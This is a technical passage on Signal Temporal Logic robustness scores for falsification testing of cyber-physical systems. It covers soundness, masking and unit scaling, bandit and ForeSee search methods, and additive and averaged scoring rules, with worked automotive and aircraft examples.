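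Each score above is the value of one predicate at one instant, possibly with its sign reversed, because minimum and maximum select values and never add or average them. This makes a score easy to trace. For example, the −1 comes from the missing braking at t = 1. But the score omits the rest of the trajectory, an effect called masking. The selection also compares metres with m/s² as if they were the same unit.

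### Between the recorded instants

These calculations used only the four recorded instants, but the signals also have values in between. The gap falls below 15 m after 0.675 s, when the car is not braking. Just before t = 1, gap − 15 is close to −2.6 and braking − 3 is −3, so the brake-at-once formula scores −2.6 in continuous time instead of −1.

For the brake-within-a-second formula, even the verdict changes, from satisfied on the recorded values to violated in continuous time. Braking doesn't reach 3 m/s² until t = 2, which is too late because the gap fell below 15 m 1.325 s earlier. The score drops from 3 to −1. From 0.8 s until just before 1 s, the gap is at least 1 m below the limit, and the strongest braking in the following second is 2 m/s², which is 1 m/s² too little.

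Fainekos and Pappas work out when samples are enough to show that the continuous signal satisfies a formula. Their method checks a stricter formula on the samples, with shorter intervals for "eventually" and longer ones for "always". The robustness must also exceed the distance that the signal can move between samples, and the formula's intervals must be longer than the largest time between samples. The example meets neither condition, because its one-second deadline is no longer than its sampling step and the braking jumps by 4 m/s² between samples, which is more than the margin of 3. Recording signals at steps much shorter than the shortest deadline avoids most such errors and usually adds little computation, because the simulator computes these values anyway.

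### Soundness, and why zero is undecided

Min-max robustness has a guarantee that a hand-written sum lacks. For every formula φ, every trajectory and every time t:

- if ρ(φ, t) > 0, the trajectory satisfies φ at t
- if ρ(φ, t) < 0, the trajectory violates φ at t

This is the soundness theorem. Fainekos and Pappas proved it for MTL, and Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues state it for STL in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*. The proof uses induction on the structure of the formula, first establishing the claim for predicates and then showing that each operator preserves it.

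- *Predicate.* If h > 0, then h ≥ 0 is true. If h < 0, it is false.
- *Not.* If −ρ(φ, t) is positive, ρ(φ, t) is negative, so φ fails and "not φ" holds. The other sign works the same way.
- *And.* If the smaller of two scores is positive, both are, so both parts hold. If the smaller score is negative, the part with that score fails, and "φ and ψ" fails with it.
- *Until, positive score.* Some candidate t′ has a positive score. At that t′, ψ scores above 0 and so does φ at every earlier instant, so all of them hold.
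- *Until, negative score.* Every candidate t′ has a negative score. For each one, either ψ fails at t′ or φ fails at some earlier instant, so no candidate works.

"Or", "if", "eventually" and "always" are abbreviations of these and need no separate proof.

The theorem does not cover a score of exactly 0. Suppose the pedestrian in the running example steps out 0.05 s later and the car brakes as before. The final gap is then 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 m. The formulas "always gap above 2 m" and "always gap at least 2 m" both score 0, because the subtraction gap − 2 is the same for > and ≥, yet the trajectory violates the first formula and satisfies the second.

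Donzé and Maler treat the sign of 0 as positive, but any fixed reading of a zero score is wrong for some formulas. When the gap is exactly 2 m, "gap at least 2 m" is true and its negation is false, but both score 0 because gap − 2 is 0 and −0 = 0.

A trajectory can also score zero without being close to a violation. Fainekos and Pappas give the example "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)". No signal can violate this formula, but a signal that stays at 0 scores max(0, 0) = 0.

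This matters little for falsification. Zhang and colleagues count an input as a counterexample only if its robustness is below 0, so they never report a false counterexample on the recorded trajectory, but their search can miss a violation that scores exactly 0. Scores of exactly 0 are the only exceptions to the threshold condition of Corso and colleagues when ε = 0. They are rare for continuous quantities such as distance, and more likely for signals that take only a few values, such as the selected gear.

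### Robustness as a distance

The size of the score also has a meaning. Take the distance between two trajectories to be the largest difference between them at any instant. Fainekos and Pappas define a trajectory's robustness degree as its distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict. Computing this directly is usually impractical, because it requires the set of all trajectories that satisfy the formula. They prove that the number from the min-max rules is never larger in size than the true distance:

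|ρ| ≤ distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict

A score of 0.4 for "always gap above 2 m" thus means that any trajectory whose gap always differs from the recorded gap by less than 0.4 m also satisfies the formula.

The score can be smaller than the distance because of "or". A trajectory violates "φ or ψ" only if it violates both parts at once, so it must move at least as far as the part that is harder to violate requires, and possibly farther. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and the requirement is that, at every moment, x lies between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Zero is 1 away from the nearest edge of each interval, so the score is max(1, 1) = 1. But together the intervals cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal has to move by 2 before it violates the requirement. "Eventually" and "until" can have the same effect because they also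 take a maximum.

The score equals the true distance when the formula is satisfied and built only from predicates, their negations, "and" and "always". Most collision requirements have this form. In the running example, lowering the last gap by 0.4 m brings the trajectory to the limit.

Whether the score can be read as a distance depends on how the engineer writes the predicates. Fainekos and Pappas define a predicate's value as the distance from the current signal value to the edge of the set where the predicate is true, but STL tools use whatever function h the formula contains. For positive gaps, "gap² > 4" is true exactly when "gap > 2" is. In the running example, "gap² > 4" scores 2.4² − 4 = 1.76, even though reducing the gap by 0.4 m is enough to break the requirement.

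Donzé and Maler's form of the guarantee covers this case. The verdict stays the same as long as each function h in the formula changes by less than |ρ| at every instant. In the example, that means gap² may change by less than 1.76. If changing the gap by 1 m never changes h by more than L, then |ρ|/L is a valid bound in metres. With gaps up to about 20 m, L is about 41 for gap², so the bound is roughly 0.04 m, which is correct but about ten times smaller than necessary.

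All these distances are between trajectories, whereas a search changes disturbances. A robustness of 0.4 m corresponds to a delay of 0.05 s for a car moving at 8 m/s, and 0.025 s at 16 m/s. Fainekos and Pappas point out that if small changes in the initial conditions move the trajectory by at most δ, and the robustness is above δ, then one simulation shows that the requirement holds for all those initial conditions. Such a bound is rarely available for a black box with a learned component, because its response can change abruptly. Without the bound, a small score is a reasonable hint that a violation is nearby, but it doesn't measure how much the disturbance has to change to cause one.

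The distance also ignores shifts in time. In the brake-within-a-second example, the car passes with a score of 3, but it would miss the deadline if it braked just as hard one second later. Donzé and Maler describe two signals that satisfy an "eventually" formula with equal robustness, one well before the deadline and the other just before it. They proposed a separate score for how far events can shift in time.

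### Where the two encodings coincide and where they part

For a simple separation requirement, the choice between a hand-written objective and a formula hardly affects the search. The robustness of "always gap above d" is the miss distance minus d, so both scores rank all safe trajectories in the same order. Subtracting d changes neither the comparisons that Nelder-Mead makes between scores nor the difference c(x′) − c(x) that simulated annealing uses. The two searches differ in when they stop. In the running example, with unchanged braking, any delay above 0.05 s violates the formula with d = 2 m, but contact requires a delay of 0.3 s.

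The same holds for other limits on a single quantity. In the transmission benchmark, the score of "always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)" is 120 minus the peak speed in that window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report scores of 0.42 for the near miss and −0.21 for the counterexample. The car in the near miss exceeds 120 shortly after the window ends, which correctly has no effect on the score.

With two quantities, the agreement depends on scaling. Corso and colleagues write the absence of a near mid-air collision as

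always (not (horizontal < 500 and vertical < 100))

with distances in feet. Its robustness is the smallest value over time of max(horizontal − 500, vertical − 100). The hand-written quantity max(horizontal/500, vertical/100) identifies the same violations but can rank safe encounters differently. Suppose two aircraft pass at the same altitude, 600 feet apart, and two others pass with one 190 feet directly above the other. The formula scores 100 for the first encounter and 90 for the second, so the second looks more dangerous. The hand-written quantity gives 1.2 and 1.9, which makes the first look more dangerous. Dividing inside the predicates (horizontal/500 < 1 and vertical/100 < 1) leaves the meaning of the formula unchanged and makes its robustness equal to the hand-written quantity minus 1. Writing a requirement in STL therefore does not remove the question of how to weigh feet of height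 against feet of horizontal distance. It only moves the question into the predicates.

Conditions and deadlines cause a deeper disagreement. The next table applies the three worked formulas to the running example, the collision after a 0.4 s delay and the creeping car.

| Trajectory | Miss distance (m) | Keep 2 m distance | Brake at once | Brake within 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1 | 3 |
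| Pedestrian 0.4 s later | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2.2 |
| Creeping car | 1.0 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

In the collision, the car hit the pedestrian but still satisfied the brake-within-a-second formula by a margin of 2.2, because it responded in time. The creeping car hurts nobody but fails both braking formulas, because it never brakes at more than 1 m/s². A search that minimises miss distance moves towards scenarios with late pedestrians, whereas one that minimises either braking formula can end up with slow cars that need no hard braking. The scores measure different requirements, so no choice of weights or units would make them agree.

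The order of events matters in a similar way. "Brake gently until the gap is below 15 m" requires the gap to fall below 15 m before any hard braking, and the smallest gap and strongest braking in a run don't show which came first.

An engineer could still write any of these scores by hand. The brake-at-once score, for instance, is the smallest value over time of max(gap − 15, braking − 3). With a formula, a tool derives this expression automatically, and the soundness theorem guarantees its sign. This helps more when a requirement has many conditions, because nested minima and maxima are easy to get wrong, and hardly at all when it has only a single separation.

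### What STL cannot express

An STL predicate uses signal values from a single instant, so, as Donzé and Maler note, a formula cannot directly compare the values of a signal at two different times. The requirement "after the pedestrian has crossed, the car returns to its earlier speed" needs such a comparison. The usual solution is to compute an additional signal, such as the stored earlier speed, or to extend the logic with an operator that shifts a signal in time.

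MTL also has no formula for limits at infinity, such as "x converges to 0". Fainekos and Pappas use the example of the signal exp(−t), which approaches 0 but never reaches it, and so violates "eventually x ≤ 0". As with liveness properties, the remedy is to add a deadline, here with a tolerance, as in "within 10 s, x is below 0.01 and stays there".

Standard STL has no operator for counting or averaging either. "The car stays in the centre of its lane for 95% of the drive" needs an extra signal that accumulates the time, or one of the extensions for frequencies that Zhang and colleagues mention. STL also has no way to express "for every pedestrian". A formula refers to a fixed list of signals, so a scene with a changing number of people needs a signal such as the distance to the nearest person.

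Finally, an STL formula is evaluated on one trajectory at a time. "The car hits a pedestrian in fewer than one in a million crossings" describes the distribution of trajectories, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. "A slightly darker image must not change the braking by more than 1 m/s²" compares two runs of the same system. A falsifier can test this second requirement by simulating both runs together and treating the difference in braking as one more signal.

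## When does the standard robustness score mislead the search?

Soundness guarantees that a robustness score has the correct sign, but most of the trajectories a falsifier simulates have positive scores. Among these, min-max robustness can fail to reflect progress towards a violation or can direct the search away from one.

### Masking and the choice of units

Under the aircraft requirement, each instant scores max(h − 500, v − 100), where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. At h = 900 and v = 300 this gives

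max(400, 200) = 400

The horizontal term masks the vertical one, so the score would be 400 for any vertical separation v from 0 to 500 ft, even though at v = 0 only the horizontal separation h keeps the aircraft safe.

Dividing each term by its threshold reverses the situation:

max(400/500, 200/100) = max(0.8, 2) = 2

Now only v affects the score, which is the same for any h from 0 to 1,500 ft. The aircraft and the requirement haven't changed, but a search that minimises the first score starts by reducing the horizontal separation, while one that minimises the second starts by reducing the vertical separation.

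Masking can also stall a search. At h = 700 ft and v = 300 ft, both terms equal 200 ft. Reducing only h to 600 ft or only v to 200 ft leaves the score at 200 ft, but making both reductions lowers it to 100 ft. If each disturbance affects only one separation, a search that changes one disturbance at a time makes no progress from this point.

Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. In their example, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The score at each instant is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). At a speed of 80, the engine term determines the score until the engine reaches 3,940 rpm. If the engineer records revolutions per hour instead, the engine term becomes 60 times larger and determines the score until the engine reaches 3,999 rpm.

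The term with the larger values tends to set the score under "or", and the term with the smaller values tends to set it under "and", which takes the minimum. Suppose the requirement is "speed below 135 and engine below 4,780 rpm", and the car is at 100 and 4,500 rpm. The margins are 35 and 280, so the score is 35 and depends on speed. If speed is measured in units ten times smaller, the margins are 350 and 280, so the score is 280 and depends on the engine.

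### Only the worst instant counts

"Always" takes a minimum over time, so it hides every instant but the worst, just as "and" hides every condition but the worst. Under "speed below 120 for 20 seconds", a car that reaches 119 once and a car that stays at 119 for 15 seconds both score 1. The second car seems the better starting point for a search, because a small increase in speed at any time in those 15 seconds would break the limit. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier proposals to average over the interval instead.

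The worst instant may also be one that the search cannot influence. For example, suppose a ship starts 5 m from a quay and must always stay more than 2 m from any obstacle. Its score is 3 at the start and remains 3 unless the ship later comes within 5 m of something, so passing another ship at 6 m scores the same as passing it at 600 m. The engineer can fix this by starting the requirement's time interval after departure.

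The slope of the score can also change abruptly when a different instant becomes the worst one. Corso and colleagues list this lack of smoothness among the reasons robustness is hard to minimise.

### Flat scores from discrete signals

Signals with only a few possible values, such as the selected gear, produce scores that stay constant over large parts of the search space. A deliberately simple example from work on ForeSee, a 2021 falsification tool, is the requirement "always gear below 6 and speed below 130". The car has five gears, so the gear condition can never fail. In fifth gear its margin is 6 − 5 = 1, so the score is min(1, 130 − speed). This is 1 at every speed up to 129, so the search gets no guidance until the car is within 1 of the speed limit.

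Discrete signals also produce many of the zero scores, for which soundness does not determine whether the requirement holds. "Gear equals 3" means that the gear is at least 3 and at most 3, so its score is min(gear − 3, 3 − gear), which is 0 in third gear. A car in third gear at speed 15 violates the requirement "if the gear is 3, speed is above 20", but the score is max(0, −5) = 0, so a search that accepts only negative scores misses the violation.

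Counting zero as a violation would catch this case. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) do so in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, reasoning that a continuous signal exactly at its limit is almost in violation anyway. With gears, this causes false alarms, because a car in third gear satisfies "gear at most 3" but scores 0. They also suggest replacing the zero with a constant of the correct sign. An engineer can get the same effect by writing the condition as "gear between 2.5 and 3.5", which scores 0.5 in third gear.

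### When the condition never happens

The standard robustness score of "if A then B" is the larger of minus the score of A and the score of B. When A is far from happening, minus the score of A is large and masks the score of B.

Under the brake-at-once requirement, the score at each instant is the larger of gap − 15 and braking − 3. If the pedestrian's closest approach is 40 m, the smallest value of gap − 15 is 25. Full braking at 8 m/s² makes braking − 3 only 5, so the score for the run is 25. A car with disconnected brakes also scores 25. Both cars satisfy the requirement vacuously, meaning only because A never happened, so the high score gives no information about their brakes.

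In this example the score still guides the search towards runs in which A happens, because it falls as the pedestrian gets closer. It gives no such guidance when A is a yes/no signal, such as "the detector reports a pedestrian".

The score can also steer the search towards the wrong runs. In the engine example, full throttle easily pushes the engine past 4,000 rpm, but it also makes the car fast enough to satisfy the speed condition. A search that first minimises the distance to A may therefore settle on inputs for which B holds by a wide margin. A violation requires a high engine speed while the car is still slow, and the masked score does not reflect the car's speed until the engine is almost at 4,000 rpm.

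### Equivalent formulas with different scores

Two formulas that are true in exactly the same cases can have different scores. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues ran into this when translating requirements from Simulink, a graphical modelling tool in which engineers draw systems as connected blocks. A switch block applies requirement a if condition c holds and requirement b otherwise. It has two natural translations:

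- (c and a) or (not c and b)
- (if c then a) and (if not c then b)

Suppose c scores 1, a scores 5 and b scores 3. The translations then score

max(min(1, 5), min(−1, 3)) = 1

min(max(−1, 5), max(1, 3)) = 3

The difference arises because minimum and maximum do not follow every law of logic. For example, "c or not c" is always true, but its score is only the absolute value of c's score. Multiplying out the second translation gives the two parts of the first plus two more, "c and not c" and "a and b". The extra parts add nothing logically, because "c and not c" is never true, and if a and b both hold, the first translation is already true. But "a and b" scores min(5, 3) = 3, the largest score of the four parts.

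The second translation therefore never scores lower than the first. In this example, its score also equals the true distance to a violation. If the three values can change independently, breaking the requirement takes either a drop of 5 in a, or drops of 3 in b and 1 in c. The largest change is smaller in the second case, at 3.

One requirement from the study limits speed to 50 km/h in third gear or lower and to 200 km/h in higher gears. (It also limits engine speed, which this example omits.) In second gear at 30 km/h, c is 3 − 2 = 1, a is 50 − 30 = 20 and b is 200 − 30 = 170, so the first translation scores 1 and the second scores 20. As the car accelerates to 49 km/h in second gear, the first score stays at 1 while the second falls steadily to 1, so only the second guides a search for speeding in low gears.

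If a program does the translation, the engineer may never know which version the search uses. Some rewritings don't change the score, though. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues also describe a translation that replaces "always" over 10 seconds with 1,001 conditions, one per time step, joined by "and". The resulting formula has more than 31,000 characters but the same score as the short one.

### Normalising by known ranges

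Dividing each predicate by a typical size, such as its threshold or the range of its signal, does not always fix the scale problem. Corso and colleagues point out that the ranges may not be known in advance. In the aircraft example, dividing by the thresholds only changed which separation was masked.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when two signals have similar scales. They used the automatic transmission benchmark and the requirement "speed below a limit and engine below 4,780 rpm", with five speed limits from 133 to 137. The baseline was Breach, a widely used falsification toolbox that minimises standard robustness. With the original units, it found a violation in an average of 11.2 of 30 runs. Multiplying speed and its limit by 10 brought the two thresholds closer together, at about 1,350 and 4,780, and the average fell to 0.4. (The paper compares 0.4 with 14.1, but that average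 includes three easier speed limits that were not part of the rescaling test.)

The engine never exceeds 4,780 rpm in this model, so only the speed limit can be broken. When speed was multiplied by ten, the engine margin was often the smaller one, and Breach directed its simulations at reducing it. When speed was instead divided by 100, the speed margin was almost always the smaller one, and Breach succeeded in 29.6 of 30 runs.

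So the best scaling here was very unequal, and choosing it required knowing which condition could fail, which the search was meant to reveal. ForeSee's developers repeated the test with a limit of 135 and also got their best results by scaling speed down.

### Effective-range scaling

Peltomäki and Porres needed scores between 0 and 1 because their falsifier, OGAN, trains a neural network to predict the score of an input before simulating it. Their method computes the standard robustness and records which predicate it came from. It then divides the score by the largest value this predicate can take, and sets negative scores to 0.

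One example is the requirement "speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds, or the engine exceeds 2,700 rpm at some point in 30 seconds". Speed ranges from 0 to 120 and engine speed from 0 to 4,800 rpm, so the speed predicate can score at most 50 and the engine predicate at most 2,100. In one run, speed peaks at 5 in the first 10 seconds and the engine peaks at 1,000 rpm. The two parts score 45 and −1,700, and "or" takes the larger score, 45. Dividing by 2,100, the largest value either predicate can reach, gives 0.02, so the run seems close to violating the requirement. Dividing by 50 instead gives 0.9, which correctly indicates that the speed is far from its limit.

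However, the division comes after the comparison, so it does not remove masking and can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose a second run has the same speeds, but its engine peaks at 2,800 rpm. Both parts of the "or" now hold, so this run is further from a violation than the first. Its standard score rises from 45 to 100, but the 100 comes from the engine predicate and is divided by 2,100, giving a scaled score of about 0.05. A search that minimises the scaled score would move towards the second run and away from a violation. Dividing inside the predicates, before the comparison, avoids this reversal because both runs then score 0.9.

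Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that a lower scaled score, which they describe as closeness in a proportional sense, does not always mean a lower standard score. In the second run, it does not show even proportional closeness, because the speed part still has 90% of its margin.

The method also requires knowing the range of every input and output, as Peltomäki and Porres (2024) state in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, which uses the same scaling. The tester chooses the input ranges but may have to guess the output ranges of a black box from earlier runs.

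### Letting a bandit algorithm choose the subformula

Zhang and colleagues run a separate search against each of the two parts of a formula, which avoids comparing the parts. An algorithm decides each round which search to continue. This choice is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to try each one often enough to judge it without wasting too many rounds on bad ones.

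Here each part of the formula is a machine, and the payout is the progress that the search has made against it. Zhang and colleagues call this the hill-climbing gain:

gain = (highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far

If the speed margin has fallen from 60 to 12, its gain is 48/60 = 0.8. If the engine margin has fallen from 900 to 810, its gain is 90/900 = 0.1. The speed search looks more promising, although the engine margin has fallen by more in absolute terms. Changing the unit of speed multiplies the drop and the starting margin by the same factor, so the gain stays at 0.8.

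They tried two standard rules for choosing the next search. The ε-greedy rule usually picks the part with the best average gain and occasionally picks one at random. UCB1 picks the part with the largest value of

average gain + c·√(2 ln(k − 1)/N)

where k is the number of the current round, N is how often the rule has already picked that part, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for parts that the rule has rarely picked, so it returns to them from time to time.

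For "always (φ and ψ)", breaking either part breaks the whole requirement, so the searches for a violation of φ and of ψ can run independently. Requirements with "or" or "if" are harder to break because both parts must fail at the same instant. The method therefore scores one part only over the instants when the other already fails.

The aircraft requirement has this form: at every instant, h is at least 500 or v is at least 100. Suppose an encounter has three recorded instants:

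| Horizontal separation (ft) | Vertical separation (ft) | Score against h | Score against v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 300 | not counted | not counted |
| 2,000 | 60 | 1,500 | not counted |
| 450 | 250 | not counted | 150 |

The search against h uses only the second instant, when the vertical separation is already too small, and tries to reduce the horizontal separation at that time. The search against v does the same for the third instant. Neither search compares feet of height with feet of horizontal distance.

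However, if a run consists only of instants like the first, neither search has anything to count, so both scores are infinite and give no guidance. Zhang and colleagues state that their method assumes each part is easy to break on its own, even if breaking both at once is hard. For "if A then B", a run in which A never happens no longer gets a finite score against B, but the search against B then has no guidance until some run triggers A.

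The table shows the average number of successful runs out of 30 for three requirements after rescaling one signal. Each average covers five versions of the requirement with different limits. Both methods used the same optimiser, CMA-ES, which keeps a population of inputs and shifts it towards those with the lowest scores. The bandit figures are for UCB1.

| Requirement and rescaled signal | Method | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
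|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and engine speed both below a limit (speed) | Standard score | 29.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
| | Bandit | 29.4 | 28.0 | 27.6 | – | 28.0 |
| In third gear, speed above a limit (speed) | Standard score | 30.0 | 20.2 | 15.4 | – | 19.8 |
| | Bandit | 29.4 | 29.2 | 28.2 | – | 29.4 |
| In normal mode, fuel mixture close to its target (deviation) | Standard score | – | 14.4 | 16.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
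| | Bandit | – | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.0 |

The bandit's results hardly change with the units. In the first row, the standard score falls from 30 successes to none for two of the five speed limits. But with favourable units, the standard score matches the bandit. On the fuel requirement, the bandit is only slightly better until the deviation is 100 times larger. With the ε-greedy rule, the first requirement gave 28.4 successes at a factor of 10, but the fuel results varied more, from 10.8 to 16.4.

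Without rescaling, UCB1 also averaged more successes than Breach on all 11 groups of requirements in the study. Two of these groups were for a system in which a neural network controls the height of a magnet above an electromagnet. The gains there were modest, with UCB1 averaging 22.6 successes against Breach's 20.8 in one group and 30 against 27.2 in the other, so the large gains in the table may not carry over to other systems.

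### ForeSee's search over the formula

The bandit method handles formulas with two parts. ForeSee extends it to formulas with more parts and several levels of nesting. It treats the formula as a tree, with the whole requirement at the top and the predicates at the bottom, and works on one path through the tree at a time.

ForeSee computes numerical scores only for the parts of the formula on the chosen path, and checks whether the other parts are true or false. At an "or", the score is infinite if another part holds. At an "and", the requirement counts as violated if another part fails. In all other cases, the score is that of the part on the path. Because ForeSee never compares numbers from different parts, differences in units cannot cause masking. The sign of the score provably never contradicts the truth of the formula, whichever path the search takes. The score covers "always" and "eventually",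 but not the general form of "until".

In the gear example, the path through "gear below 6" still gives a flat score, but the path through "speed below 130" gives 130 − speed at all times. ForeSee has to discover which path is better, and it does so with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Lee and colleagues used to choose disturbances for aircraft. Here the branches of the tree are subformulas instead of disturbances:

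1. Starting at the top, UCB1 chooses a branch at each level until it reaches a predicate. Branches that ForeSee has not tried yet come first.
2. CMA-ES runs for ten generations, minimising the score for that path.
3. ForeSee computes the relative drop in the score, much like the hill-climbing gain, and uses it to update the value of every branch on the path.
4. The process repeats, resuming earlier searches where they stopped, until it finds a violation or runs out of time.

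There is one path for each predicate, so the extra effort grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

The developers compared ForeSee with Breach on 30 requirements for the transmission, the fuel controller and a free-floating robot. Each tool had 30 runs of up to 15 minutes per requirement. ForeSee succeeded more often on 25 requirements, and on 15 of those the difference was about half of the runs or more. On an adapted version of the gear example, Breach found a violation in at most two runs and ForeSee in at least 29.

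Breach did better than ForeSee on four requirements, but clearly better on only one. Violating that requirement meant making every part of the formula fail, and each part was hard to violate. No branch was better than the others, so ForeSee wasted the time it spent comparing them. How much comparing is worthwhile depends on the formula. On one requirement, ForeSee did worst when it never returned to branches that had looked poor, and on another it did worst when it returned to them most often.

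Choosing a path does not fix the other problems. If the only useful predicate is about a gear, its score is still flat. The score for "always" still depends only on the worst relevant instant.

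## What other ways of scoring a formula exist, and do they still agree with its meaning?

The bandit method and ForeSee keep the standard score of each condition and change which condition the search works on. Other methods change the scoring rules, replacing the minimum and maximum with sums, averages or smooth functions. More of the trajectory then affects the score, but some of these rules can give a positive score to a trajectory that violates the formula.

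### Three tests of a scoring rule

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compare rules by three properties, for formulas in which "not" applies only to single predicates:

- *Soundness:* the verdict that the score gives always matches the truth of the formula.
- *Monotonicity:* if one predicate's score falls and the others stay the same, the formula's score does not rise.
- *Sensitivity:* if one predicate's score changes and the others stay the same, the formula's score changes too.

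Min-max robustness is sound, except that a score of 0 does not decide whether the formula holds. It is also monotonic, because lowering one number never raises a minimum or a maximum. It fails the third test, sensitivity, because of masking. A search that stops at the first counterexample needs sensitivity only among trajectories that satisfy the formula.

A rule can be sound without being monotonic. TeLEx, a tool that learns formulas from example trajectories, gives higher scores to trajectories that only just satisfy a formula, because it is designed to find tight limits. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, a predicate with a positive margin x scores 1/(x + e⁻ˣ) − e⁻ˣ. A margin of 1 scores 0.36 and a margin of 10 scores 0.10, so a search that starts at a margin of 10 and minimises this score moves towards even safer trajectories.

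### Valued Booleans and the additive rule

The Valued Booleans framework, which Lidén Eddeland and colleagues applied to falsification, stores the verdict and the margin separately, as in (true, 3) or (false, 2). The verdict follows ordinary logic, so any rule for the margins is sound. The framework also distinguishes (true, 0) from (false, 0), whereas a min-max robustness of zero leaves the verdict undecided.

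For each operator, the tester can choose between min-max and an additive rule. The additive rule for "and" combines margins x and y as follows:

- both parts true: true, with margin 1/(1/x + 1/y)
- one part false: false, with the margin of the false part
- both parts false: false, with margin x + y

The first line is also the formula for the resistance of two resistors in parallel. Margins of 1 and 3 give 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. If the larger margin drops to 2, the result drops to 0.67, whereas the minimum stays at 1. The smaller margin has more influence. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, with the larger margin still at 3, gives 0.43.

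Swapping true and false gives the rule for "or", so two true parts score x + y. In the earlier aircraft example, the margins of 400 and 200 feet add to 600, and reducing either separation lowers the score. However, the sum treats a foot of height like a foot of horizontal distance. If only one part of an "or" is true, its margin alone sets the score, so the additive rule is not always sensitive to both parts either.

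"Always" applies the "and" rule to all instants and includes the time step δt, so that the score does not depend on how often the simulator records. If m₁, m₂, … are the margins at the recorded instants and all are positive, the score is

1/(δt/m₁ + δt/m₂ + …)

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues use sketched traces to show what this rule detects. The table shows simplified versions of those traces, with ten instants one second apart, and adds the mean margin for comparison.

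| Margins at the ten instants | Minimum | Additive | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dip: 3 nine times, 1 once | 1 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Two dips: 3 eight times, 1 twice | 1 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| Deep dip, very safe otherwise: 30 nine times, 0.5 once | 0.5 | 0.43 | 27 |
| Deep dip, fairly safe otherwise: 4 nine times, 0.5 once | 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.7 |

The second trace comes close to a violation twice, so the search can try to cause one at either point. The additive score is 0.25 for the first trace and 0.21 for the second, but the minimum is the same for both.

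The additive rule does worse on the third trace. The margin drops to 0.5, but the other nine instants are so safe that the score is higher than for the single dip to 1. In the fourth trace, the other instants are less extreme, and the additive rule, like the minimum, ranks the deeper dip as more dangerous.

This error is limited because, with ten instants one second apart, the additive score always lies between a tenth of the minimum and the minimum itself. Any trace that dips below 0.25 therefore scores lower than the first trace, however safe it is otherwise.

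The mean has no such limit. If the dip in the third trace reached 0, the mean would still be 27, so the score guiding the search would not show that a violation was close. *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) studies a rule that uses the mean for satisfied "always" formulas. The score's sign still matches the verdict because the rule does not average when the formula is violated.

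Their example shows why an average can still help. A car with adaptive cruise control followed another car for 30 seconds, and the search varied how hard the lead car accelerated and then braked. When the lead car sped away, the margin was smallest at the start, so min-max gave all such runs the same score, while the mean differed between them.

A falling mean does not always lead to a crash, though. In the crash that Ramezani and colleagues describe, the lead car accelerated hard and then braked hard, and the cruise control reacted too late. When the lead car accelerated at 1.2 m/s² or less, every run was safe, even though the cars tend to stay closer together in such runs.

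The additive rule gains sensitivity by giving up some laws of logic. For example, "φ and φ" means the same as φ but scores half as much when φ is true. Automatic translation can also change the score. The version of "always" with 1,001 conditions is harmless under min-max, but it leaves out the factor δt, which makes the additive score 100 times smaller at a time step of 0.01 s. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conjecture that the score from any sensitive rule must depend on at least one of the order, bracketing or repetition of conditions.

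### Time robustness and averages over time

Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes, and they also combined it with the size of the margin. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, describe the combination as a function that gives, for each margin c, how long the formula keeps a margin of at least c. If the margin is 3 for two seconds and 1 for the next four, after which the formula fails, the function gives six seconds for a margin of at least 1 and two seconds for a margin of at least 3.

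A search needs a single number, and the area under this function is a natural choice. Here the area is 1 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 10. Adding up the margins over time also gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, which suggests using averages over time.

Akazaki and Hasuo's averaged STL adds averaged versions of the time operators. For "averaged eventually[a,b] φ", the positive score is

1/(b − a) × ∫ₐᵇ M(τ) dτ

where M(τ) is the highest score of φ between a and τ, or 0 if φ has not yet scored above 0. In one of their examples, an airbag must operate within 10 ms of heavy braking, and its signal jumps from −1 to 1 when it does. An airbag that operates after 1 ms scores 0.9, and one that operates after 9.99 ms scores 0.001. Standard robustness is 1 for both.

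The "averaged always" operator can extend a requirement beyond its deadline. Suppose a car must not reach fourth gear in the first 4 seconds, so the search looks for inputs that make it shift up early. Standard robustness is 1 for every shift after 4 s. Akazaki and Hasuo add "and averaged always[4,10] (not in fourth gear)". A shift at 9 s now scores 5/6 and a shift at 5 s scores 1/6, which guides the search towards earlier shifts. They prove that the original requirement has a positive score whenever the extended formula does.

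Averaged STL averages positive and negative values separately, because a single signed average can make a run that meets the requirement look like a violation. In the run with a shift at 5 s, the extra condition scores 1 for one second and −1 for five, so the signed average is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67, although the car met the original requirement. The search uses the positive score, which is 1/6.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) instead adds an operator that changes which trajectories pass. The operator compares a threshold with the total time a condition holds, so it can express "the car stays in the centre of its lane for 95% of the drive". The paper also defines a robustness score for the extended logic and proves it sound.

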